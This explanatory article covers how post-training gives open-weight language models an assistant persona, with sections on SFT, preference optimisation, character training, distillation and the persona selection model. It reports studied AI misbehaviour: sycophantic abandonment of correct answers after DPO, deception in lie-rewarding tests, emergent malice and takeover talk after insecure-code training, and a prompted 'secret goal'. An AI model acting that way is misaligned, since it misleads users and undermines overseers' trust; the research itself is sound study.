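# Why open-weight language models carry a post-training personality, and what has become of base models

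## What is a base model, and what does post-training add?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a model is open-weight if anyone can download those numbers and run the model. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text, and the result is called the base model. Most open-weight models have also been post-trained, which means the developer trained them again to act as an assistant. Post-training gives a model a recognisable manner, in which it answers questions, declines some requests and refers to itself as an AI. This manner is stored in the same file as the model's knowledge of chemistry or French. Some developers publish the base model as well, and others do not.

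### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again, and repeating this step, as Lambert explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), produces a text one token at a time. To train the model, the developer takes real documents, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss:

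loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the tokens in the document. The formula has no term for a user, a request or a correct answer.

Predicting text well takes considerable competence. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue reliably only if it has learned how to multiply. Similarly, to continue a forum thread well, a model needs some representation of who is arguing and how each of them writes. The essay uses the word "persona" for a character the model can speak as, with consistent traits, values and style. A base model can produce a great many personas, but its training hasn't made any of them its own.

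A base model continues documents. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on post-training, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organisations, a search query on plant breeders' rights and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model of the same size, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models got the fact right, but the base model produced the kind of page on which such a sentence might appear, rather than a reply.

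### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI documented the whole training of its Olmo 3 models, so they make a convenient example. In the first stage, **pretraining**, the model predicts the next token across a general corpus of up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). For the largest AI models, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). Pretraining turns random numbers into a general predictor of text and gives the finished model most of its knowledge.

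**Mid-training** keeps the same objective but changes the data. For Olmo 3, it used 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, followed by another 50 or 100 billion that taught the model to handle long documents. Mid-training strengthens chosen skills and can determine whether later training works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which one reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models, whose mid-training was dense in reasoning, but failed entirely on Llama models, which had no such mid-training. The Olmo 3 team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the mid-training data, and many other base models are trained on such material too, so a model labelled "base" may already have learned from assistant-style text.

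Sources differ on whether mid-training belongs to post-training or to the making of the base model. The RLHF Book at one point lists it among post-training techniques, whereas Ettinger and colleagues count it as part of making the base model, and their published Olmo 3 Base has been through it. The second convention is more useful for reading download pages. By that convention, a base model is the model that exists after all of pretraining, including mid-training, and before any post-training.

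**Annealing** means lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, to zero or close to zero towards the end of pretraining. Developers usually feed in their best data at the same time, and the loss falls much faster than before. Annealing overlaps so much with mid-training that the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "annealing-style phase". *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) got the best results in its small-scale experiments when the learning rate declined only over the last tenth of training. The paper also recommends that developers release the model as it was before the decline, because that version is a better starting point for further training.

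Everything after this point is post-training. It normally opens with **supervised fine-tuning** (SFT), in which the model trains on example conversations. The loss is the one from pretraining, except that only the assistant's words count towards it:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y the assistant's reply. The steps are also gentler. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter gives a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the pretraining of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for its SFT. What SFT changes is the kind of text that comes out, a reply where there used to be a continuation. The chapter includes an exercise in which readers can watch this happen. They take a base model with about one billion parameters and train it on No Robots, a set of roughly ten thousand human-made examples. At the start the model rambles, repeats the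 prompt and emits garbled role markers. A few hundred steps later, the same prompts get concise answers that end where they should.

**Preference optimisation** works on pairs of answers. Lambert illustrates it with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer talks of the Apollo program and a descent to the lunar surface, the other of people who built a special rocket and came home safely. Neither is wrong, but a judge, human or machine, will prefer the second. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to predict such choices, and then adjusts the language model to maximise

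E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and π is the model in training. π₀ is the reference model, normally the model as SFT left it. The KL term measures how far the probabilities of the two have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer against that of the rejected one, measuring both relative to the same reference model:

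loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

with y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. By either route, preference optimisation changes which of many passable answers the model tends to give, and hence its tone, length and warmth.

The last stage, **reinforcement learning with checkable rewards**, replaces the judge with a program. The model attempts a problem, the program compares the final number with the known answer or runs the code against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This changes how long the model reasons, when it checks itself and when it stops. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that such training cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. It also notes that projects on reasoning and agents often skip preference optimisation. The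 order of stages is usual but not fixed. For R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no SFT.

Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds. *Controllable AI* (2026) holds that SFT mostly elicits and formats abilities that the base model already has. The RLHF Book takes a similar view of post-training as a whole but denies that the change is superficial. It gives the example of the Allen Institute's small OLMoE model. The institute released a second version with new post-training and essentially the same pretraining, and the average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. It is still unclear whether large-scale reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or only brings out old ones.

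Post-training effort has grown. DeepSeek used only about 5% of R1's computing power for it. Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) includes estimates by the analysts SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026, pretraining falls from 67% of all computing to 7%, while post-training rises from 5% to 55%. These figures are weak evidence about any particular open-weight model, because both companies are closed and the figures cover everything they run. They suggest, though, that the difference between a base model and the product built on it is growing.

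### One question, put three ways

The RLHF Book suggests that a base model given only the text "What is the capital of France?" is likely to continue with questions about the capital of Germany and then the capital of Italy. This would be an obtuse reply in a conversation, but on the web such a question often appears in a quiz or worksheet, where the next line is another question.

The same base model will typically supply "Paris" if the question is laid out as a dialogue, with one line labelled as the human's and a second, labelled as the assistant's, left blank. An answer is the likeliest text to fill that blank. The model's weights are unchanged, but the layout makes it probable that the document is one in which a helpful party speaks next. Marks and colleagues describe this as the traditional way to get a rudimentary assistant out of a base model, and mention a 2021 version in which Amanda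 Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations ahead of the user's request. The method's weakness is that the transcript could continue after the answer, so the model may also write the human's next question or drift off topic. Slides from a spring 2026 course at the University of Washington show a base model that was given "What is 2+2?" in a question-and-answer layout. Its output gave the answer as four, joked that differentiating it gives zero, and continued with a passage in Chinese about catching up with light.

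A post-trained model receives the question inside its chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark where each message begins and ends and whose it is. The last of these tokens opens the assistant's turn. The model returns a sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris", followed by an end-of-turn token, at which the software stops generating. It responds this way because every conversation in its post-training had this layout. With these tokens in place, it doesn't need sample dialogues like Askell's fourteen conversations.

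### A persona in the prompt and a persona in the weights

Developers can also set a persona with a system prompt, a text at the start of the conversation that gives the model instructions and that the user normally does not see. The RLHF Book uses the example of a friendly chatbot that always responds in the style of a pirate. The model computes p(y | s, x; θ), the probability of a reply y given the system prompt s, the user's message x and the weights θ. A system prompt changes s but not θ, so the pirate persona disappears when the prompt is deleted.

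Post-training changes θ, so the persona it produces remains when s is empty. The same chapter includes a short exchange in the format of the Tülu models, with no system prompt. When the user asks how things are going, the model replies that it is just a computer program without feelings and offers help. Researchers call this default persona of a post-trained model the Assistant. When the pirate prompt is removed, such a model returns to the Assistant, while a base model returns to plain continuation of text.

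Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the Assistant persona, but not the system prompt that the company uses in its own chat service. Whoever runs the model can write another prompt or use none. Researchers can also influence a persona without changing the prompt or the weights. In a method called steering, they add a chosen direction to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. The effect lasts only while the direction is being added. Marks and colleagues cite work in which injecting internal features for sycophancy or sarcasm made the Assistant sycophantic or sarcastic.

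### Open weights, open source and checkpoints

"Open-weight" means only that a model's trained parameters are available, while "open source" is a stricter standard. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, classes Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as open-weight, and reserves "open source" for models such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, whose makers also release training data and code. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because they come with much, but not all, of their data. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation behind the standard definition of open-source software, requires open-source weights to come with the code that produced them and information about the data, but not the data themselves. Its explanation of *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* argues that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its training data. Even this milder standard is rarely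 met. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe the definition requires.

A release under either label may or may not include a base model. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that moment. For Prelude 9B, announced on 2 December 2026, the European consortium OpenEuroLLM saved a checkpoint every 2,400 steps, or about every 20 billion tokens, for a total of nearly five hundred over a run of ten trillion tokens. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up and then fell over the last fifth of the run. The consortium published intermediate checkpoints, one from just before the decline and one from after it, as well as the final base model. In its *Prelude 9B* announcement, OpenEuroLLM describes the result as "a base model, not an assistant",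 with no refusal behaviour and no conversational ability, and promises a post-trained version within weeks. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) reports that the data for the final phase were still in preparation, so outsiders can compare the checkpoints from before and after that phase but cannot yet repeat it.

Post-training adds more versions. From Olmo 3 Base, Ettinger and colleagues made a Think model that reasons at length before it answers, an Instruct model that answers directly, and a set of RL-Zero models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base. They released all of these along with the base and the intermediate checkpoints. Other developers produce a similar range of versions, with names like "instruct", "chat" and "thinking" for the post-trained ones, but many publish only the post-trained ones.

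## How does post-training put a personality into the weights?

A post-trained model's personality comes from whatever its training examples have in common, and no separate part of the model holds it. If a developer trains on questions about tax law, Python and bereavement, the answers share hardly any content, but they all address the user politely, keep to the request and refer to the speaker as an AI. Every example pushes the weights towards those habits, so they become the model's default behaviour. Most of this happens through training the model to imitate example replies and training it on comparisons between replies, and the mathematics of each method explains a good deal about the resulting character.

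### What supervised fine-tuning teaches

SFT keeps the pretraining loss but counts only the assistant's words. In practice, the developer writes each conversation out as one sequence of tokens and multiplies each term of the loss by a mask mₜ, which is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all the others:

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A chapter from the publisher Manning lists this masking among the few practical differences from pretraining, along with much smaller batches.

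Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building language models, uses an example to explain why developers mask the user's words. If a request has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 50, about 95% of the terms in an unmasked loss come from the request, so training mostly teaches the model to reproduce what users type. With the mask, all the terms come from the answer. The model still uses the request, because each prediction depends on everything before it.

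Suppose a user writes that a program won't compile, and the example reply is "Could you paste the error message?" Training raises the probability of "Could" after that message, then of "you" after "Could", and so on up to the token that ends the turn. This teaches the model how an assistant responds to such a user, but doesn't directly train it to predict what users write.

The loss also has no term that penalises changes in how the model predicts the user's turns. The same weights predict both speakers, so the assistant's habits could spread to text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. In an experiment on OLMo 3, described below, they sometimes did.

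SFT is also limited because each example shows the model one acceptable reply, but not what would make another reply worse. Preference optimisation provides that comparison.

### Tilting the probabilities

Preference optimisation maximises the expected reward r minus a penalty for moving the model π away from the reference model π₀:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL term is the average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the new model's replies. It is zero if the model has not changed, and grows as the model assigns more probability to replies that are unlikely under the reference model.

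This objective has an exact solution, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* gives as

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all replies add up to one. The new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. Fix the prompt, and differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each reply, using a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one. At the maximum,

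r(y) − β (log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every reply, log π(y) must equal log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the solution.

A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the reference model has three possible replies to a prompt and gives only 2% of the probability to the one in the style of an assistant. That reply gets a reward of 1, the other two get 0, and β is 0.1.

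| Reply | Probability before | Reward | Multiplied by | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant-style | 0.02 | 1 | e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 | 0.9978 |
| Second | 0.58 | 0 | 1 | 0.0013 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0.0009 |

The assistant-style reply rises from 2% to about 99.8%. The other two replies become very rare, but the second is still 1.45 times as likely as the third, as before. The result depends heavily on β. At β = 0.5 the assistant-style reply would reach only 13%, and at β = 1 only about 5%.

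This produces a default character because the judge tends to reward the same manner across thousands of prompts. If raters like answers that open with a direct response and close with an offer of further help, training makes such answers more likely on questions about both cooking and law, and the model generalises the habit to prompts that nobody rated.

The formula also shows that, in the ideal case, preference optimisation cannot produce a reply that has probability zero under the reference model, whatever its reward. The new character therefore consists of behaviour that the reference model could already produce, however rarely. The formula does not show whether that behaviour came from pretraining or SFT. Because the formula includes the reference model's probabilities, one could in theory solve for them.

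### Where real training departs from the formula

The solution assumes that the probability of each reply can be adjusted separately. In a real model, billions of shared weights determine the probabilities of all replies together, and the developer trains for a limited number of steps on a limited number of prompts. Raising the probability of one reply therefore changes the probabilities of others, and the ratio between two replies with equal rewards may change. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, derives its loss from the exact solution but leaves open how well a model trained this way generalises to prompts unlike those in its data.

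Developers also change the objective. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 3, which covers about 105,000 prompts, has no KL penalty. Without one, nothing in the objective favours the old proportions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself drives a model towards a few outputs, and that a KL term only counteracts this, so developers must tune β carefully.

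DPO adjusts the probabilities that SFT produced, and any later stage adjusts the result of DPO, so it is hard to tell which stage produced a given trait. To separate the stages' effects, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trains the same models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or by GRPO (a common reinforcement learning method), and SFT followed by both in either order. In most cases, the stages before the last use balanced data so that the model reaches the last stage without a strong preference for either side.

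Lambert describes an even more complicated recipe that spread in 2026, in which a developer trains several specialist models and then trains one final model to match them. Xiaomi introduced it with MiMo-V2-Flash, and developers have also used it for DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and other models. The final model's character then depends on several specialists, so the formula for a single reward and a single reference model describes it only loosely.

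The departure from the formula that matters most for personality is that the developer may not know what r rewards. In DPO, r is whatever best explains why one set of answers won and the other lost, which may include differences that nobody intended. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced such a case in OLMo 3 7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They had the model answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could get right, and then had a simulated user object. They repeated this with eleven different objections, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and counted how often the model gave up its correct answer. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, and stayed there through the last stage.

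The preference data contain no example of this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs involve more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only eleven pairs, each time with good reason. The behaviour came from the models that wrote the answers. In a large part of the data, the winning answer came from Qwen3-32B and the losing one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The large model is a better writer, but it is also 22.5 times as likely to give in under pressure. The reward that best fits such labels is the logarithm of how much likelier the large model is than the small one to write a given answer, so training rewarded whatever the large model does more often, including giving in. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the small model's answers won, the trained model's rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. Across fifteen further pairs of answer-writing models, the logarithm of the ratio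 between the two models' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate (R² = 0.76).

DPO does not always have this effect. In the official version of Tülu 3 8B, the rate fell slightly at the DPO stage. The preference pairs for that version came from a mixed pool of models, with GPT as the judge. When the researchers rebuilt the data with the two Qwen teachers, the rate more than doubled. A developer who chooses teachers for the quality of their answers may therefore also be choosing a temperament.

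### Character training

Developers can also shape personality deliberately. In *Lecture 13* of a course on post-training, Lambert defines character training as post-training designed to build traits, values and manner into the weights. The methods are still SFT, preference optimisation and synthetic data, but developers select and score examples for how the model expresses itself. They may, for instance, remove stock phrases such as "Certainly" from the data.

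Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open implementation of character training in *Open Character Training*. They started from three small models that their makers had already post-trained (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and gave each model eleven personas in turn, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. The method has three steps.

1. The researchers write a constitution for the persona, a list of about ten statements in the first person. One line for the humorous persona begins "I am not afraid to gently tease".
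2. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of questions in character. The student answers the same questions without the constitution. DPO then treats the teacher's answers as preferred and the student's own as rejected, with β = 0.1 and two extra loss terms for stability and generalisation.
3. The student, now partly in character, writes further training data about itself. It produces 10,000 reflections, such as a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it plays both sides. One round of SFT on these texts completes the training.

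In the last step, the model fills in details that the constitution left out. For example, a Llama model being trained to be nonchalant said its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

Training changed the models' manner more than the substance of their answers. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model replies that it can't help. The sarcastic version jokes about the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talks of rivers carving stone, but both still decline. To measure the change, the team offered a model two traits at a time from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one without naming it, and had a judge model identify the choice. They used 25,000 such answers to compute a chess-style rating for each trait. The three models' trait rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after each was trained on the loving constitution.

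They also tested whether a persona lasts by telling the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. They trained a classifier to recognise which of the eleven personas each answer came from. Personas that came from a system prompt often collapsed into a generic helpful assistant. Steering held up well on two of the models and poorly on Qwen. Character training did best on average. In another test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model had to continue after "Tell me more". With all three steps, the classifier's score (F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. Without the third step, the models' writing about themselves, the scores fell to 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

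These results are good evidence that a developer can replace one default character with another at little expense. They are weaker evidence of how a default character first arises, because all three models already had an assistant persona. GLM 4.5 Air was the teacher and also judged some of the tests, which could favour the trained models, and the shared teacher may partly explain why the three models became so alike. Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of ability except in the malicious persona, whose constitution asks for subtly bad advice. That is fair on average, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, fell from about 55 to 48 with the flourishing persona, which puts humanity's good first, and to 47 with the loving one.

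Later experiments have examined what makes such training work. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends constitutions that describe who the model is, in line with earlier findings that explanations of values generalise better than rules or demonstrations. It also found that a Gemma model did not improve until it had trained on more than about two million tokens. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on a constitution, first with synthetic documents, then with SFT, and finally with reinforcement learning in which a judge scored obedience to the constitution. The rules included a preference about cheese and a pro-American preference. The model had neither beforehand, so the researchers could attribute any sign of them to the training. The effect was harder to see for the rules on honesty and harm, which the model already partly followed.

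Companies disclose their aims more readily than their methods. Lambert's lecture traces Anthropic's practice from a 2021 paper on making an assistant helpful, honest and harmless. In 2022 the company introduced constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, and in 2023 it published Claude's list. In 2024, Claude 3 became the company's first model to go through a stage called character training. Amanda Askell, who worked on it, has said in an interview that researchers write down traits, and the model then invents questions that bear on a trait, answers them and ranks its own answers by how well they express it. The process uses no human ratings, though Anthropic has said that researchers check closely how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

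In late 2025, Claude models began to refer to a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced, and a researcher extracted long passages of it from a model. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in supervised training. The constitution it published in January 2026 is a long prose text on who Claude should be and why. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, states how the finished model should behave, so outsiders can check the model for deviations from it. A constitution is instead used to train the model, and the developer discovers its effects afterwards.

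Neither company publishes enough for anyone to repeat the training, and Lambert points out that outsiders cannot tell how hard a company works to make its models match its documents. Both companies also keep their flagship models closed. Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open-weight models, are only now becoming more interested in character training, according to Lambert. So the personality of a downloaded model may come more from its general training data than from a written description of a character.

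### A preference that spreads to the user's turn

If the model played the Assistant only during the Assistant's turn, the Assistant's preferences should not affect what the model predicts a user will type. Nguyen (2026) tested this on open-weight models in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, using a method that Marks, Lindsey and Olah had applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the prompt, a user announces that a coin flip will decide between a harmless task, such as planning a week of statistics revision, and a harmful one, such as planning a terrorist attack. The prompt ends just before the user reports the result. A neutral predictor should give heads and tails equal probability, whereas a model whose predictions are influenced by the Assistant's preferences will give a higher probability to the side that leads to the harmless task.

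Nguyen paired each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones and wrote four versions of each pair, swapping the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each. Across the resulting 400 items, any tendency to pick "heads" or the first task cancels out. The bias is the average probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, so zero means a fair coin. In the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, the base models stayed near zero, with Qwen 2.5 72B as a mild exception. Most of the post-trained models favoured the harmless task, and within each family the larger ones generally favoured it more. Gemma 3 4B slightly favoured the harmful task, which Nguyen could not explain.

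Ettinger and colleagues released the checkpoint from each stage of OLMo 3's training, which makes it possible to see when the bias appears. The base model behind OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct had a bias of +0.10, meaning it predicted the harmless outcome 55% of the time. SFT left this roughly unchanged. After DPO the bias was +0.40, or 70%. The final reinforcement learning stage hardly changed it on plain-text prompts, but increased it further on prompts that used the chat template with the user's turn left open. OLMo 3 32B Think went through the same stages, including DPO, but its bias stayed near the base model's value throughout.

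DPO alone is therefore not enough to produce the bias. Nguyen attributes the difference to the data. The Instruct model's preference pairs rank chat replies and so reward good conduct as an assistant, while the Think model's pairs contrast strong and weak reasoning. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that, for the 7B models, both DPO stages draw on the same pool of prompts. The Instruct version turns off the long reasoning and adds multi-turn conversations and pairs ranked by a GPT model. Nguyen did not train models on these parts separately, so the study can't show which of them matters.

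The 32B model had some preference for harmless tasks before post-training, which complicates the account of DPO as the sole origin. Nguyen converted the activations at each layer into a provisional prediction of the coin. In the base model, the bias reaches +0.31 near the end of the network, but the last layers cancel most of it. SFT removes much of this hidden bias. DPO then raises it to about +0.60, and most of it survives to the output, so the preference strongly affects the model's predictions only after DPO.

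Nguyen argues that the model did not simply learn from post-training what users are like, because safety training contains many harmful requests and should lead a model to expect more of them. A second experiment supports this argument by showing that the prediction about the user changes with the assistant's character. It used Llama and Qwen models that other researchers had trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. This training makes an assistant broadly malicious, even though the users in the data ask ordinary, innocent questions. The bias in Llama 3.1 8B went from +0.08 to −0.14 after the sporting advice and to −0.17 after the financial advice, which means the model now expected the harmful task. In Qwen 2.5 14B it dropped from +0.62 to about +0.11.

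The Assistant may still be a distinct character that also influences text outside its own lines. Alternatively, post-training may have changed the underlying predictor, so that no neutral predictor remains. Nguyen's results fit both explanations.

### Manners and names from other models

Developers often take their training examples from another company's model, a practice known as distillation. OLMo 3 Think's SFT stage used about 2.3 million pieces of reasoning written by Qwen's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The SFT loss, which is the same whoever wrote the replies, rewards the student for giving high probability to the teacher's exact words. These include the teacher's usual openings, its way of declining requests and, if nobody has removed it, its name. The name is easy to remove, but habits spread thinly over the whole dataset are harder to find. Blank and colleagues tried to filter out the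 examples responsible for OLMo 3's sycophancy and could not do so without discarding a large part of the data.

The best measurement of misnaming is a 2026 survey, *Who do LLMs self-identify as?*, which asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, five times each. It used no system prompt and left out providers that insert hidden instructions. About 60% of the models gave a name other than their own at least once, but the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. Wrong names made up about 8% of all answers, and most of them were ChatGPT or Claude. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude in roughly 95 to 100% of cases, and OLMo's Instruct models named ChatGPT just as consistently. An earlier sweep of 102 models, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, found misnaming rates of 39% for Kimi K2.5 and 77% for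 DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale.

A wrong name doesn't prove distillation. The web is full of conversations with ChatGPT and Claude, so a model that learned from it what an AI assistant is like may give the most familiar name. Claude models sometimes answer in Chinese or Russian that they are Qwen or DeepSeek, and hardly anyone would conclude that Anthropic copied those models. It is stronger evidence of distillation if a model keeps giving the same wrong name than if it gives many different ones. Perceptron Mk1 misnamed itself in 88% of its answers, but it claimed more than a dozen identities and seems to have had no settled one.

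However, a model that names itself correctly may still have been shaped by another model. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) used riddles and invented scenes to question sixteen models indirectly about their origin. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a wrong origin ranged from none to about four in five. For both Kimi and Qwen, that share fell steeply from one version to the next. Developers can evidently train away a wrong name, and doing so need not change the rest of the model's character.

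*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it?* tested whether models that call themselves Claude also write like Claude. In July 2026, Kimi K3 said it was Claude in four of ten runs. Three days later it no longer did, probably because Moonshot had made a correction on its servers. The researchers then told several models in the system prompt that they were Claude, and counted phrases that Claude favours. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 88% of its answers with a phrase like "I want to be direct with you". GLM 5.2 did so in 12% of its answers by default and in 42% when told it was Claude. With that prompt, it also overused "I appreciate", which appeared in 61% of its answers, compared with 1% of the real Claude's. Kimi K3 used the opening in 11% of its answers whether or not it was told it was Claude. GLM thus seems to have learned a Claude-like character that a prompt can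 bring out, while Kimi has a single default manner that doesn't depend on the name.

GLM was also more honest when told it was Claude. In scenarios that rewarded lying, it lied in more than 60% of cases with no system prompt and in 22% with the Claude prompt. But a prompt that only called it a helpful assistant had a similar effect, so most of this change was not specific to Claude.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) used language models to detect who wrote a text. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, correctly attributed most texts from earlier Kimi and Qwen models to their makers, but tended to mistake the newest releases for Claude or GPT. The detectors also attributed most texts by MiniMax M2.5 to Claude. That model came out in February 2026, the same month that Anthropic, a competitor, accused MiniMax of distilling Claude. The result for Kimi is compatible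 with its low count of Claude's phrases. That count used a short, hand-picked list of phrases and a single Claude model for comparison, and a detector that reads a whole text can pick up habits the list misses.

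## Is the assistant persona selected from pretraining or created afterwards?

In the ideal case, preference optimisation only reweights replies that the reference model could already produce, which leaves open where the Assistant came from. Pretraining may produce many characters, one of which post-training selects, or post-training may create something that the base model lacked. The answer matters to anyone who wants to train a downloaded model further, since a character that was only selected should be easier to replace.

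### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues named the first view the persona selection model. They claim that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. They also claim that post-training then refines the model's picture of one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves.

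They do not claim that this idea is new. In "Simulators" (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus described a language model as a system that can run any character in its training text without being any of them. The blogger nostalgebraist discussed related ideas in "the void" (2025). The 2026 essay adds a clearer statement of the idea and a survey of the evidence.

The essay treats training examples as evidence about who the Assistant is. Before post-training, the model has many hypotheses about this character, some likelier than others. A training example with prompt x and reply y then changes their probabilities roughly according to Bayes' rule:

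P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) · P(y | x, character)

Suppose the model assigns a 99% probability to an honest assistant and 1% to a malicious one. The honest assistant would put a security hole in 1% of its programs, and the malicious one in 50%. Training on one program with such a hole raises the probability of the malicious assistant to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. Real training shifts the probabilities more slowly and less completely. Because this formula reweights whole characters, an example about code can change what the model writes about history. The exact solution for preference optimisation reweights only the replies to one prompt.

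This would explain some odd experimental results. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and they began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Another model was trained to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. When the user messages in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, the training does not make the model broadly malicious, because complying with a request is weak evidence of malice.

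A sceptic can object that these explanations came after the results. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so the theory might equally have predicted a sloppy assistant. A reasonable reply is that the vulnerabilities in that dataset appeared unprompted and for no apparent reason, and that hardly anyone alive uses those bird names. Still, successful predictions made in advance would be more convincing.

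Some of the evidence comes from how assistants describe themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the stock example in stories of AI takeover. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded any of this, but pretraining text is full of people describing themselves and includes plenty of stories about AIs that make paperclips.

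### How early the traits appear

If post-training selects a persona, the traits it selects from should already exist in the base model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. A base model can't follow a system prompt that tells it to be evil, so they described a man called Alex who intends harm and had the model continue a passage about what he does with a neighbour's lost wallet. They averaged the model's activations over the evil continuations and subtracted the average over harmless ones. This gave them a direction, called a persona vector, that they could use to steer the model.

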